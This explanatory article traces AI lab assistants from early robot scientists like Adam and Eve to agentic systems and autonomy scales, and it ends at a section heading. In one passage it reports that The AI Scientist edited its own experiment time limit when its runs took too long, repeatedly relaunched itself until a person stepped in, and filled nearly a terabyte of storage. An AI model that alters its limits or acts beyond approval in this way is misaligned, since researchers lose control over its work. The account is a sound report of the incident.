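# AI Lab Assistants and the Move from Tool to Autonomous Actor in Scientific Research

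## Experiments, laboratory automation and the first robot scientists

An AI lab assistant is an AI system that scientists use in laboratory work. Many only give a person something to consider, such as a predicted protein structure or a plan for making a molecule. These systems are tools, because nothing in the laboratory changes until someone acts on their output. Other systems choose an experiment, send commands to the instruments and use the result to choose the next experiment. A system is an autonomous actor when its decisions take effect without a person carrying out or approving each step. The term does not imply consciousness or moral standing.

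Autonomous actors in this sense are older than chatbots. In 1990 a program at George Mason University in Virginia ran its own electrochemistry experiments, and by 2009 a robot at Aberystwyth University in Wales had generated and tested 20 hypotheses about yeast genes.

### The steps of an experiment

An experiment starts from a question, such as which yeast gene carries the instructions for a certain enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction). A biologist proposes an answer, the hypothesis, and designs a test of it. The test might be to delete the suspected gene from some yeast cells and grow them beside normal cells, with and without a nutrient that the enzyme helps to make. Somebody has to pipette the cells and nutrients into small wells and then measure the growth. Analysis of the measurements might show that the altered cells grow poorly unless they get the nutrient. The biologist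 then believes the hypothesis a little more or a little less, and usually has a next experiment in mind.

Machines took over these steps out of order. Handling and measurement were automated early. Automatic laboratory devices date back to at least 1875, companies sold increasingly complex ones after the Second World War, and in the early 1980s the clinical chemist Masahide Sasaki opened the first fully automated laboratory. According to *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025), early automated systems yielded little science until chemists paired them with Design of Experiments, a family of statistical methods for deciding which combinations of conditions to test. In the 1990s drug companies added miniature reaction vessels and ran many tests in parallel, an approach called high-throughput experimentation. Software had been doing some of the analysis, and even proposing hypotheses, since the 1960s.

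People still mostly choose the research questions. Ross King, a computer scientist, led two of the early robot projects. His survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (August 2026) finds that present systems rarely decide which problems are important, and that people largely fix the systems' instruments, materials and permitted actions beforehand.

### Basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, write code or draft a laboratory procedure. On its own, it only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it plans, uses software or an instrument, reads the result and continues. Agents that operate instruments are recent, and the early robots did not use language models.

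A self-driving laboratory runs experiments in a closed loop, meaning that the results of one experiment determine the next without a person choosing it. An algorithm selects an experiment from a range that people have defined, automated equipment runs it, and the algorithm uses the data to update its predictions before selecting again.

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that its users operate remotely through software. It is easily confused with a self-driving lab, and Carnegie Mellon University has used both terms for any remote-controlled automated lab. But a person can make every decision in a cloud laboratory. Jessop-Fabre and Sonnenschein, in *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* (2019), distinguish cloud laboratories, which carry out a human operator's instructions, from robot scientists, which also generate the hypotheses and design the experiments.

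An automated machine carries out fixed instructions, such as measuring 96 vials in the order a technician typed in. It becomes autonomous to the extent that it chooses what to do. If its software reads the first results and picks which vials to measure again, it has a little autonomy.

Laboratory robots can work on a huge scale without any autonomy. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland et al., 2015) describes industrial robots that screen millions of compounds for possible drugs by testing every one in turn, without using the results of earlier tests along the way. Most laboratory robots follow the pattern that *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey et al., 2010) describes as typical: a scientist sets up a sequence of operations, the system executes it, and the scientist analyses the results.

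### From given data to chosen data

DENDRAL, which a Stanford University team built in the 1960s and 1970s, did scientific reasoning but no laboratory work. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg led the team, which included Edward Feigenbaum, Carl Djerassi and Bruce Buchanan. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes the problem as finding the most plausible structure for an organic molecule given its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses, which give clues about how the atoms were joined. DENDRAL searched candidate structures, using rules about how molecules break apart to keep the search manageable. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from molecules whose structures chemists already knew.

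Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) call the DENDRAL program the first expert system for scientific hypothesis formation. An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge in coded form. DENDRAL worked on whatever spectrum a chemist supplied. If two chemical structures fitted the spectrum equally well, the program could not run another measurement to tell them apart.

BACON, a program that Pat Langley began in the 1970s, varied one quantity at a time and looked for equations that fitted the numbers. It rediscovered several laws this way, including the ideal gas law and Coulomb's law of electrical force. In some early runs, though, a person calculated the values the program requested and typed them in, instead of measuring them in an experiment.

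Jan Żytkow and two colleagues at George Mason connected FAHRENHEIT, a descendant of BACON, to a real electrochemical cell, so that no one had to type in the data (Zytkow, Zhu and Hussam, 1990, *Automated Discovery in a Chemistry Laboratory*). King counts this as the first time an AI system directly controlled laboratory equipment. The experiments used a method for detecting traces of toxic metals in water. An electrode applies pulses of voltage to the sample, and the resulting current shows a peak for each metal. The position of a peak identifies the metal and its height gives the concentration, but both change with the size of the pulse. FAHRENHEIT's task was to find the equations that describe those changes.

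FAHRENHEIT designed the experiments on one computer, and a second computer ran them in the cell. The data went back to FAHRENHEIT, which fitted equations and continued the investigation from those results. It first repeated one measurement 20 times to measure how reliable the readings were, because the electrode was a hanging drop of mercury that deteriorates with use. The researchers used 7,200 data points to settle on seven measurements per drop. In a second run of 50 minutes, the program tried seven pulse sizes, located 21 peaks and found six regularities. The regularities that the team could compare with the chemists' own results matched them within experimental error.

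People still prepared the samples and had to step in between the two runs, since the program could not use its own finding about the mercury drop. Its autonomy was narrow but real. According to the paper, many chemistry laboratories of the time already had computers that collected data automatically, but they did so in a predetermined pattern, with the theoretical work left until afterwards. FAHRENHEIT instead built its theory while the experiment was running and chose the next measurements that would help the theory most.

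### Adam

The next turning point was a robot that tested explicit hypotheses about living cells. The first version had to rediscover what biologists already knew. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) gave it a logical model of how yeast makes a group of amino acids and the task of working out which gene was responsible for which reaction. The robot worked with mutant strains, each lacking one gene and unable to grow without some added nutrient. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, only eight of the pathway's 16 genes gave usable mutants, and only nine of its 22 chemicals were available.

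The software chose experiments in a loop, according to a lecture from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. For each possible experiment, it worked out whether each remaining hypothesis predicted growth or no growth. It then estimated the total cost of reaching an answer if it ran that experiment first, ran the one with the lowest estimate, and repeated the process until only one hypothesis remained.

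Suppose there are eight hypotheses. If four predict growth and four predict none, either result of the experiment eliminates half of them. Even a cheap experiment is no use if all eight predict the same result, because it eliminates none. This explains how the strategy could beat the rule of always running the cheapest experiment next, which cost three times as much to make the same progress. Choosing experiments at random cost a hundred times as much. The strategy was also competitive with human performance on the same problem.

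King's survey credits all this to Adam, but Sparkes and colleagues say Adam was commissioned at the end of 2005. The 2004 robot was a semi-automated predecessor, and Adam later repeated that robot's experiments with slightly better results.

*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam's own contribution, which concerned "orphan" enzymes. Biochemists believed that yeast had these enzymes, but the database the team used listed no gene for them. Adam formed hypotheses using a model of yeast metabolism that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals.

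1. Find a reaction in the model that has no gene attached to it.
2. Look up genes in other organisms that encode an enzyme for the same reaction.
3. Search the yeast genome for genes with a similar sequence.
4. Propose that the matching yeast gene encodes the orphan enzyme.

Logicians call this kind of inference abduction. It proposes a fact that, if true, would explain what is already known. To test the proposal, Adam took a yeast strain that lacked the gene and chose nutrients close to the missing reaction in its model. If the hypothesis was right, adding the nutrient should change the growth of the altered strain differently from that of normal yeast. The differences were likely to be small, so Adam grew 24 copies of each combination of strain and nutrient, arranged so that the influence of a warm corner of the plate could not be mistaken for an effect. Three robot arms moved the plates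 between freezer, incubators and optical readers. The system could start more than a thousand experiments a day and took about 6.6 million growth measurements in all.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The growth data gave statistically significant support for 12 hypotheses that had no previous evidence. Another six were already in the scientific literature but missing from Adam's database. The team treated these six as a check that the method could find right answers, although the growth data for one of them were not statistically significant. Of the remaining two hypotheses, one also lacked statistically significant support and the other was probably wrong.

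The word "confirmed" needs qualification because the growth evidence is indirect, and the team ran direct laboratory tests on the proteins from only three of the 20 genes. All three results matched Adam's conclusions, but one of those genes was among the six already known, so only two of the 12 new findings have direct support.

Adam's hypothesis about a gene called BCY1 was probably wrong. King describes Adam as revising the probabilities of its hypotheses, but the 2009 paper reports a narrower figure for each one, the chance of seeing so clear a difference in growth if the samples were labelled at random. For BCY1 that chance was below one in 10,000, and all 11 nutrients that Adam tried had the predicted effect. Yet BCY1 was already known to have a role in regulating other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the growth pattern. The statistics were sound, but Adam's hypotheses could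 not have included this explanation because its model contained no regulation of any kind.

King, Rowland and colleagues respond to the objection that Adam discovered nothing because its builders had put the answers in. The objection goes back to Ada Lovelace's remark in the 19th century that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could only do what people knew how to order it to do. They concede that the new knowledge was modest but deny that it was trivial, since biochemists had been looking for the genes behind one of the enzymes for about 50 years. That seems fair, because the people who chose the problem and wrote the model did not know the answers. Adam also relied on people to keep it running. It could work unattended for a few days, but its makers advised having a technician nearby.

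### Eve

Eve, the robot that Williams and colleagues presented in 2015, searched for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. It tested compounds on two yeast strains grown in the same well. In one, a parasite's gene replaced one of the yeast's own, and the other carried the human version of that gene. A promising compound slows the growth of the first strain but not the second.

Eve had three modes of working. It first screened a random part of its chemical library, then retested the hits at several doses to rule out false positives. In the third mode, it fitted a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, then used the predictions to pick the next 64 compounds to test. It favoured compounds with high predicted activity and those whose predicted activity was most uncertain, so that the search would not narrow too early to one family of molecules.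 Eve then added the new results to the model and repeated the cycle. It could not make new molecules, so it chose from the untested ones in its library.

Williams and colleagues call each model that Eve fitted a hypothesis, but Adam's hypotheses were claims about what a gene does, and an experiment could provide evidence against a particular one. Eve's model was used to find active compounds, and it could be good at this without explaining why any of them worked.

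Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound already under study as a cancer drug, strongly inhibits an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. The parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times more sensitive to it than the human one. Eve ran this screen for new uses of existing drugs in its first two modes, without the learning cycle, so the finding is a success for automation. The argument that intelligent selection of compounds saves money rests on separate economic modelling.

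### Four classes of system

King treats Adam and Eve as the starting points of two approaches, Adam's driven by hypotheses and Eve's by efficient search of a space of experiments. Language models have since added a third element. His survey sorts the resulting field into four overlapping classes and separately grades the systems' autonomy on a six-level scale.

| Class | What it does | Examples |
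|---|---|---|
| AI scientific assistant | Supports one or more research tasks under close human direction | Literature search, image interpretation, code generation |
| Agentic scientific system | Plans and carries out research in many steps on a computer; need not touch physical materials | Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating and ranking biomedical hypotheses |
| Self-driving laboratory | Selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain | Eve |
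| AI scientist | Forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises the hypotheses | Adam |

Under this scheme, King reserves the fourth class for systems that complete the whole cycle from knowledge to hypothesis to experiment and back, and he holds that a break anywhere in it makes the system a tool again. A model is not an AI scientist just because it makes valuable predictions or writes a research paper. King has some stake in this definition, since it makes his own robot the first member of the most ambitious class. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, agrees that Adam closed the loop between designing experiments, collecting data and building a model, but places it with Eve and FAHRENHEIT among the partial integrations, none of which combined all the abilities that scientific discovery requires.

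## What separates a system that produces outputs from one that acts

Under King's rule, a break anywhere in the research cycle turns a system back into a tool, regardless of which step people take over. In one laboratory, a scientist might pick the hypothesis and robots do everything else, while in another the software picks the hypothesis and a technician does the pipetting. Both systems would count as tools, even though the people in them have very different jobs.

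The move from AI that assists researchers to AI that does research independently looks more like uneven progress than a leap, though writers on AI and science often divide systems into just two kinds. *Eye on AI*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, contrasts chatbots, which talk, with agents, which do things. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) describes a "qualitative leap" from AI that helps with work people have defined to AI that does original research independently. But the survey also finds that most of the 50 or so systems it covers are good at only two or three of the six stages of research.

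It is more useful to ask five separate questions about a system:

1. Who chooses the next step? If the system does, it matters whether it has three options or three million.
2. Who carries the step out? This could be a scientist, a robot or the staff of another company.
3. Does the step take effect before a person reviews it? Some plans wait for a signature, and others start the pump at once.
4. Does the result feed the system's next choice?
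5. Can anyone undo the effect? A researcher can delete a file but cannot recover a used-up sample.

The first three answers determine whether a system is an autonomous actor, and the fourth shows whether an autonomous actor also runs a closed loop. Reversibility determines how much good a later review can do, but it has no bearing on whether the system acted.

Early laboratory machines were autonomous in some ways but not others. Industrial screening robots carried out every test but chose none of them, while FAHRENHEIT chose its measurements but needed people to prepare the samples.

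### Hard cases

The table applies the questions to six cases. Apart from AlphaFold, they are generic examples.

| Case | Who chooses? | Who carries it out? | Effect before review? | Result feeds next choice? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | A person | A person | No | No | Yes, by ignoring the prediction |
| Thermostat on an incubator | The thermostat, between on and off | The heater | Yes | Yes | Usually, unless the cells die |
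| AI-written protocol that a technician follows to the letter | The AI | The technician | Not formally | Only if someone returns the data | Depends on the experiment |
| Optimiser that runs a lab overnight with three settings | The optimiser, within limits | The equipment | Yes | Yes | No, but the limits restrict the damage |
| Agent that orders work from a contract laboratory | The agent | The contractor's staff | Yes, if it can spend without approval | Yes, if the data go back to it | Only until the work starts |
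| Agent that writes a control script and is then removed | The agent, in advance | The script and the instrument | Yes, if nobody reads the script first | Not the agent's | Depends on the experiment |

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its database holds more than 200 million predicted structures. One of them may lead a biologist to spend months on a drug target, so AlphaFold has a lot of influence on laboratory work. But it does not act, because a person decides what to do with each prediction. If another program used a prediction to start an experiment without human approval, AlphaFold would be the same model, but it would be part of an autonomous actor. An autonomous actor is therefore a whole arrangement of software, equipment and permissions, not a model alone.

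A thermostat seems to qualify as an autonomous actor, since it switches the heater on without approval, measures the result and responds. It is simpler to accept it as a trivial case than to add a condition that excludes it. A person chose the target temperature and the switching rule, so the only decision left is whether the heater should be on or off.

The overnight optimiser differs from the thermostat mainly in how much it chooses. If it can set the temperature, the flow rate and the amount of catalyst to ten values each, it has 1,000 possible experiments to choose from, and nobody may be able to predict which it will run. Still, a chemist who approved the limits beforehand has in a sense reviewed all 1,000. That review is adequate only if the chemist considered combinations, since a high temperature and a low flow rate might each be safe alone but dangerous together.

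When a technician carries out every step of an AI-written protocol, the AI is a tool because nothing happens until the technician starts work. But a person's physical involvement in an experiment is poor evidence that they are exercising judgement. A technician who cannot tell a sensible step from a dangerous one is not reviewing the protocol. A chemist who carefully reads a robot's plan before pressing start does all of the checking, even though the robot does the physical work.

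An agent that orders experiments from a contract laboratory is acting, even though people do all the bench work. Its order commits money and sets other people to work before anyone responsible for the research has seen it. The contractor might refuse a dangerous order, but its staff would be checking whether the job was safe and feasible, and probably not whether it was worth doing. Changing only a permission setting, so that a scientist has to approve each purchase, makes the same agent a tool again.

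When an agent writes a control script, its decisions take effect only when the script runs, and by then the agent may no longer exist. An instrument following a fixed script is ordinary automation, but if nobody read the script before it started, the agent's decisions still took effect without approval. The script might also contain a rule such as "if the yield is below 40%, raise the temperature". Results would then determine the next step, but the agent could no longer revise the rule.

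### Systems that reason while people do the bench work

Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, do much of the reasoning in a research project but none of the bench work. *Nature* published papers on both on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams say that a scientist would always be in the loop. The experiments show at which stages scientists were involved.

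Co-Scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist types in ordinary language. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 language model. One agent generates hypotheses from the scientific literature, and another criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, using simulated debates for the leading ones, and the winners gain rating points as chess players do. Other agents combine and rewrite the leading hypotheses, and the tournament continues in a feedback loop that processes only text.

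The main laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers had Co-Scientist search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses. Oncologists then read the 30 top-ranked hypotheses and selected five drugs, favouring those that might affect several of the disease's mechanisms. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited cancer cells grown in the laboratory.

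Three out of five is a good rate, but Co-Scientist and the oncologists achieved it together, and the test cannot separate their contributions. Not all the candidates were new, either. Binimetinib had already had limited success on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients, and Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease.

In a second test, the team asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia and gave the system no expert feedback. Gottweis and colleagues describe this as proposing drugs "without oversight", though experts again chose which three to test. Only KIRA6 worked. It reached half of its full effect at 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line, compared with 180 in a line of non-leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold margin, but the drug needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar to have the same effect in two of the other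 leukaemia lines, so it was more potent against the non-leukaemia cells than against those two lines.

Another test needed no new bench work. Microbiologists had worked out how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. Given the question and a little background, Co-Scientist took two days to reach the same explanation and ranked it first. This is good evidence of its reasoning, but the microbiologists chose the question knowing that it had an interesting answer, which researchers normally find out only by doing the research.

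Gottweis and colleagues leave it to future work to connect Co-Scientist to automated equipment, which would let it receive experimental results without a person relaying them.

Robin came closer to a closed loop because the data from its first experiments shaped its next proposals. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed looking for drugs that help a layer of cells behind the retina to engulf and clear away debris. The work was divided like this:

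| Stage | What Robin did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an approach | Reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms and picked one | Named the disease |
| Choosing drugs | Proposed and ranked 30 candidates | Selected the top five |
| First experiment | Suggested the type of test | Changed one of the materials and ran the test |
| Analysis | Wrote and ran the analysis code | Uploaded the data, specified the analysis and checked it with their own |
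| Follow-up | Recommended measuring which genes had become more or less active | Ran the experiment and did the initial data processing |
| Second round | Proposed more drugs, including ripasudil | Tested ten of them |

The best drug in the first round was Y-27632. In the second it was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that works in a similar way. According to the paper, nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease.

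*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's announcement (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), credits Robin with all the hypotheses, experiment choices and data analyses. This slightly overstates Robin's role. Robin suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. The analysis also needed a human check. Robin's analysis agent, Finch, found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, whereas the human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold. Both analyses found an increase, but anyone relying on Finch alone would have greatly overestimated the drug's effect.

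Whether Robin chose its own next step is also less clear than it seems. The version used in the experiments was free to decide which of its component programs to call, and when, but this freedom made little difference because it nearly always called them in the same order. The team therefore rewrote it as a fixed sequence of code, which was more stable and easier to use. The rewritten version still chose the drugs but followed a set procedure.

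Co-Scientist and Robin are very capable, but both are tools, since nothing happened to any cells until a person decided to run a test. According to AACR, Robin's developers estimate that it cut the work of reaching an experiment-ready idea from more than 300 hours to less than two. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* describes a chemistry system, Chemist-X, that goes further. It uses closed-loop laboratory experiments to test reaction conditions written by a language model, whereas Robin relies on people to upload the data.

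### Whether running code counts as acting

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners, does machine-learning research and never handles a physical sample, yet it is further from being a tool than Robin is. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes how the system's language models propose an idea, compare it with published work and write code for an experiment, which the computer runs immediately. If the code crashes, the system records the error and may try to repair the code. If it works, the results help determine which version to develop further. The system then writes and reviews a paper about the findings.

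People were involved but did not approve individual experiments. For a trial at a conference workshop, the researchers supplied the workshop's theme, selected the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three papers. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. Lu and colleagues say that without the filtering the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, at greater cost. If so, the filtering does not count against the system's autonomy, but the one-in-three success rate still applies only to selected work.

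Reviewers of the field disagree about whether running a program counts as carrying out an experiment. King lists The AI Scientist's automation of experiments as "none" because the system is purely computational, while a table in *The more you automate, the less you see* lists it as carrying out experiments. The second description seems better for machine learning, where the object of study is a program and running it is the experiment, but in chemistry a researcher who simulates a reaction has not carried it out.

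Running code can also have effects that nobody wanted. *The AI Scientist* (2024), an earlier paper on the system, reports that it once wrote code that kept relaunching the system until a person had to step in. Another run filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments took longer than the researchers allowed, the system sometimes edited the time limit instead of making the code faster. It had few technical restrictions at that stage. The effects were small and mostly reversible, but the system caused them without anyone's approval. Running code therefore counts as acting, and how serious the action is depends on what the code can reach.

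A system that acts can reach people. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Empirical Loop*, connected a team of agents to online platforms for psychology experiments. The agents designed a study of visual memory and mental rotation, collected data from 288 participants, analysed the results and wrote them up. They then used the same data for two more studies. The researchers had chosen the field and supplied established tests. Each study cost about $114 to produce, and the single round of data collection cost about $4,500 in payments to participants. The agents collected the data by running code, as they did for the analysis, but collecting it also took up participants' time, which could not be given back.

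### What philosophers require of an agent

So far "acting" has meant having effects without a person's approval, but many philosophers would require more. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) finds no consensus among computer scientists on what "agent" means and argues that language models have made the confusion worse.

The standard theory of action, which comes largely from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, requires intention. A chemist who pours acid into a flask to start a reaction performs an action, but if the chemist sneezes and knocks the acid in, it is an accident, even though the chemistry is identical. Davidson located the difference in the causes. The chemist's desire to start the reaction and belief that the acid would do it together caused the pouring.

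On one theory, an AI system acts only if it has something like beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that some systems might. It draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. According to the paper, if this works well for a system, that is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent, especially if we cannot explain its behaviour otherwise.

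The same paper considers the objection that a language model may have no settled beliefs, since its answers can change with the wording or the user. The worry is reasonable, but inconsistency alone cannot show that a model lacks beliefs, because human experts are inconsistent too and we still credit them with beliefs. When Ghareeb and colleagues repeated identical comparisons between Robin's hypotheses, the language model acting as judge picked the same one 88% of the time, while human experts did so 61% of the time.

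*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. A model's words may be about things in the world because the model produces them using a link between its internal states and those things. The paper argues that this would not show that the model uses the link intentionally. The word "enzyme" could refer to enzymes without the model meaning anything by it. The paper concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people sometimes attribute to them.

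Luciano Floridi's account of agency does not depend on whether a system has beliefs. He describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can pursue a goal successfully without understanding anything. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and J. W. Sanders set three conditions for being an agent. The system must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside trigger, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. An ordinary thermostat fails the last two conditions because it responds only to changes in temperature and always follows the same rule.

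Whether a system meets these conditions depends on how detailed the description of it is. A chemist who sees only the overnight optimiser's settings and results will say that it changes its strategy as it learns. A programmer who reads the code may see one fixed procedure working on a growing table of data. Floridi and Sanders accept this and ask only that people state which description they are using.

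"Autonomous actor" is a weak notion of agency like Floridi's, but even weaker because it counts the thermostat as an actor. It is useful because a laboratory can usually answer the five questions from its records and permission settings, without first settling whether a language model has a mind. But we can't determine from those answers whether the system deserves blame or credit for what it did.

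### The objection that instruments have always acted

If acting does not require a mind, perhaps there was never a transition from tool to actor. Sociologists and historians of science argued that instruments have agency long before language models existed. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described research at the Salk Institute, where Latour had spent two years observing a group that studied hormones. They paid particular attention to "inscription devices", equipment that turns a material sample into a figure or diagram. Scientists argued over these figures and diagrams, and once they agreed, they tended to forget the equipment that had produced them. Latour later argued that anything that makes a difference to what happens is an actor, human or not.

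Andrew Pickering developed a related idea, which he called the "dance of agency", in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). Scientists build a machine and stand back to see what it does. It often does something unexpected, so they change the machine, their theory or their aims, and try again.

FAHRENHEIT's experiments fit the description well, because the mercury drops deteriorated and the researchers had to limit the measurements they took from each one. If changing the course of the research in this way makes a drop an actor, then a laboratory that installs an AI agent is only adding one more actor to the many it already has.

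The best reply is that FAHRENHEIT, not the drop, selected the next experiment. Adam's predecessor likewise compared the possible experiments before it ran one. A mercury drop or a spectrometer can rule out some experiments and suggest others to the people watching, but it does not compare them. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* makes the same distinction when it separates cloud laboratories from robot scientists. Pickering's account also allows for this distinction, because he held that people have plans and goals in a way that material things do not. Software that selects experiments to reach a goal does not fit easily into either category, which is some reason to think it is new.

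The objection still has some force, because no one has unlimited experiments to choose from. Robin designed a test that used fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers ran it with beads because those were what they could get. The available supplies changed the experiment after both the AI and the researchers had made their choices.

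## Scales that grade the autonomy of scientific AI

A system's autonomy can be described by separately asking who chooses a step, who carries it out and who reviews it. Most writers on scientific AI prefer a single number, on a scale from ordinary software to a machine that does science by itself. Many such scales now exist, and they sometimes differ on which of two systems is more autonomous.

### From undersea vehicles to laboratories

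The ancestor of these scales came from work on undersea vehicles, not science. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms from a distance, and how far a computer could help. In a system then under development at MIT, an operator could teach an arm to unscrew a nut, leave the computer to do it, and take back control by pulling on the stick.

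The ten levels describe ways to divide work between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 3, the computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person is free to ignore. At level 5, it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it, and at level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10, it does the whole job without help or direction.

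A tool becomes an autonomous actor between levels 5 and 6. If the scientist is asleep, a system at level 5 waits to run the experiment, while a system at level 6 runs it.

Sheridan and Verplank meant the levels as a map of design options and thought a fully autonomous vehicle unlikely. In a 2020 paper hosted by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

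One weakness of the ten levels is that a single number doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore graded four functions separately in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An industrial screening robot would score high for carrying out tests and close to zero for choosing them, while AlphaFold would score high for analysis and zero for action. The three researchers presented the model as a guide to which functions to automate and how far, and warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

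Many laboratory scales are modeled on the levels of driving automation that the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) drew up for cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the lineage of such scales from undersea vehicles through cars to AI agents, and cites the driving levels as proof that a scale of this kind can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

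### King's six levels

King wants researchers to describe progress with one autonomy scale instead of several overlapping ones. His own scale has six levels, based on how much people intervene in the research.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Only the calculations, searches or transformations that someone requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
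| 1: Task autonomy | One bounded task, such as analysing data or searching the literature | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Several linked tasks; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research programme and intervene repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a fixed question and range of experiments | Set the objective, the available actions and the operating limits |
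| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and communicates conclusions within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and runs long programmes | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

At higher levels in the table, people decide less often and in less detail. At level 1 they define each task, at level 3 only the range of permitted experiments, and at level 4 little more than the field and the budget.

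The step from level 2 to level 3 only roughly matches the move from tool to autonomous actor, because level 2 includes both systems that need human approval and systems that only need a person to transfer information. An agent that orders tests from a contract laboratory without approval is an autonomous actor, but it would probably rank at level 2 if a student had to upload the results.

### A formula for the autonomous scientist

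*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing systems into three levels and gives a formula for each.

Their level 1 is a "computational oracle", a trained model that answers the questions people put to it. Its formula is the standard one for training: among the available models, pick the one with the smallest average error on the data. A level 2 system, the "automated research assistant", receives a goal and a set of software or instruments and chooses a limited sequence of actions. When it has finished, control returns to the scientist, who also supplied the hypothesis. Level 3 is an "autonomous scientific partner" that carries out the whole cycle of discovery with minimal human intervention. Its formula is:

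π* = arg max E[ Σ γᵗ · I(Hₜ ; sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to infinity

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing the next action from what the system knows. At step t the system has knowledge and evidence, sₜ, and a set of hypotheses, Hₜ. It takes an action, aₜ, such as running an experiment, and reaches a new state, sₜ₊₁. The reward, I, is the information that this new state provides about the hypotheses. An experiment that is certain to eliminate half of a set of equally likely hypotheses has a reward of one bit.

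The formula adds up these rewards over an endless series of steps, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor, γ, of 0.9, a bit of information is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and about 0.35 after ten steps. Suppose the system can either learn one bit immediately or spend ten steps preparing an experiment that will yield two. With γ at 0.9, the two delayed bits are worth about 0.7, so the system takes the quick result, but with γ at 0.95 they are worth about 1.2, so it prepares the better experiment. Since results are uncertain, the formula averages over the possible outcomes (E), and the best policy, π*, has the highest average total.

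Unlike a level 2 system, a level 3 system here has no end point at which control returns to a person, and it can change the set of hypotheses as it works.

The formula is an ideal, and none of the survey's examples works this way. Calculating it exactly would mean averaging over the results of all future experiments, including tests of hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet. Adam's 2004 predecessor did something similar on a small scale by estimating the cost of reaching an answer from a fixed list of hypotheses. Co-Scientist instead ranks its ideas through staged debates.

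The formula also has no term for cost or danger, and it gives a bit of information the same weight whether the question is trivial or important. It does not specify who carries out the action, so a technician who runs whatever experiment the system proposes would satisfy it as well as a robot would.

Wei and colleagues add a fourth level for the future, a "generative architect" that invents instruments, methods and conceptual frameworks. King's level 5 includes many of the same abilities.

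### Separate grades for hardware and software

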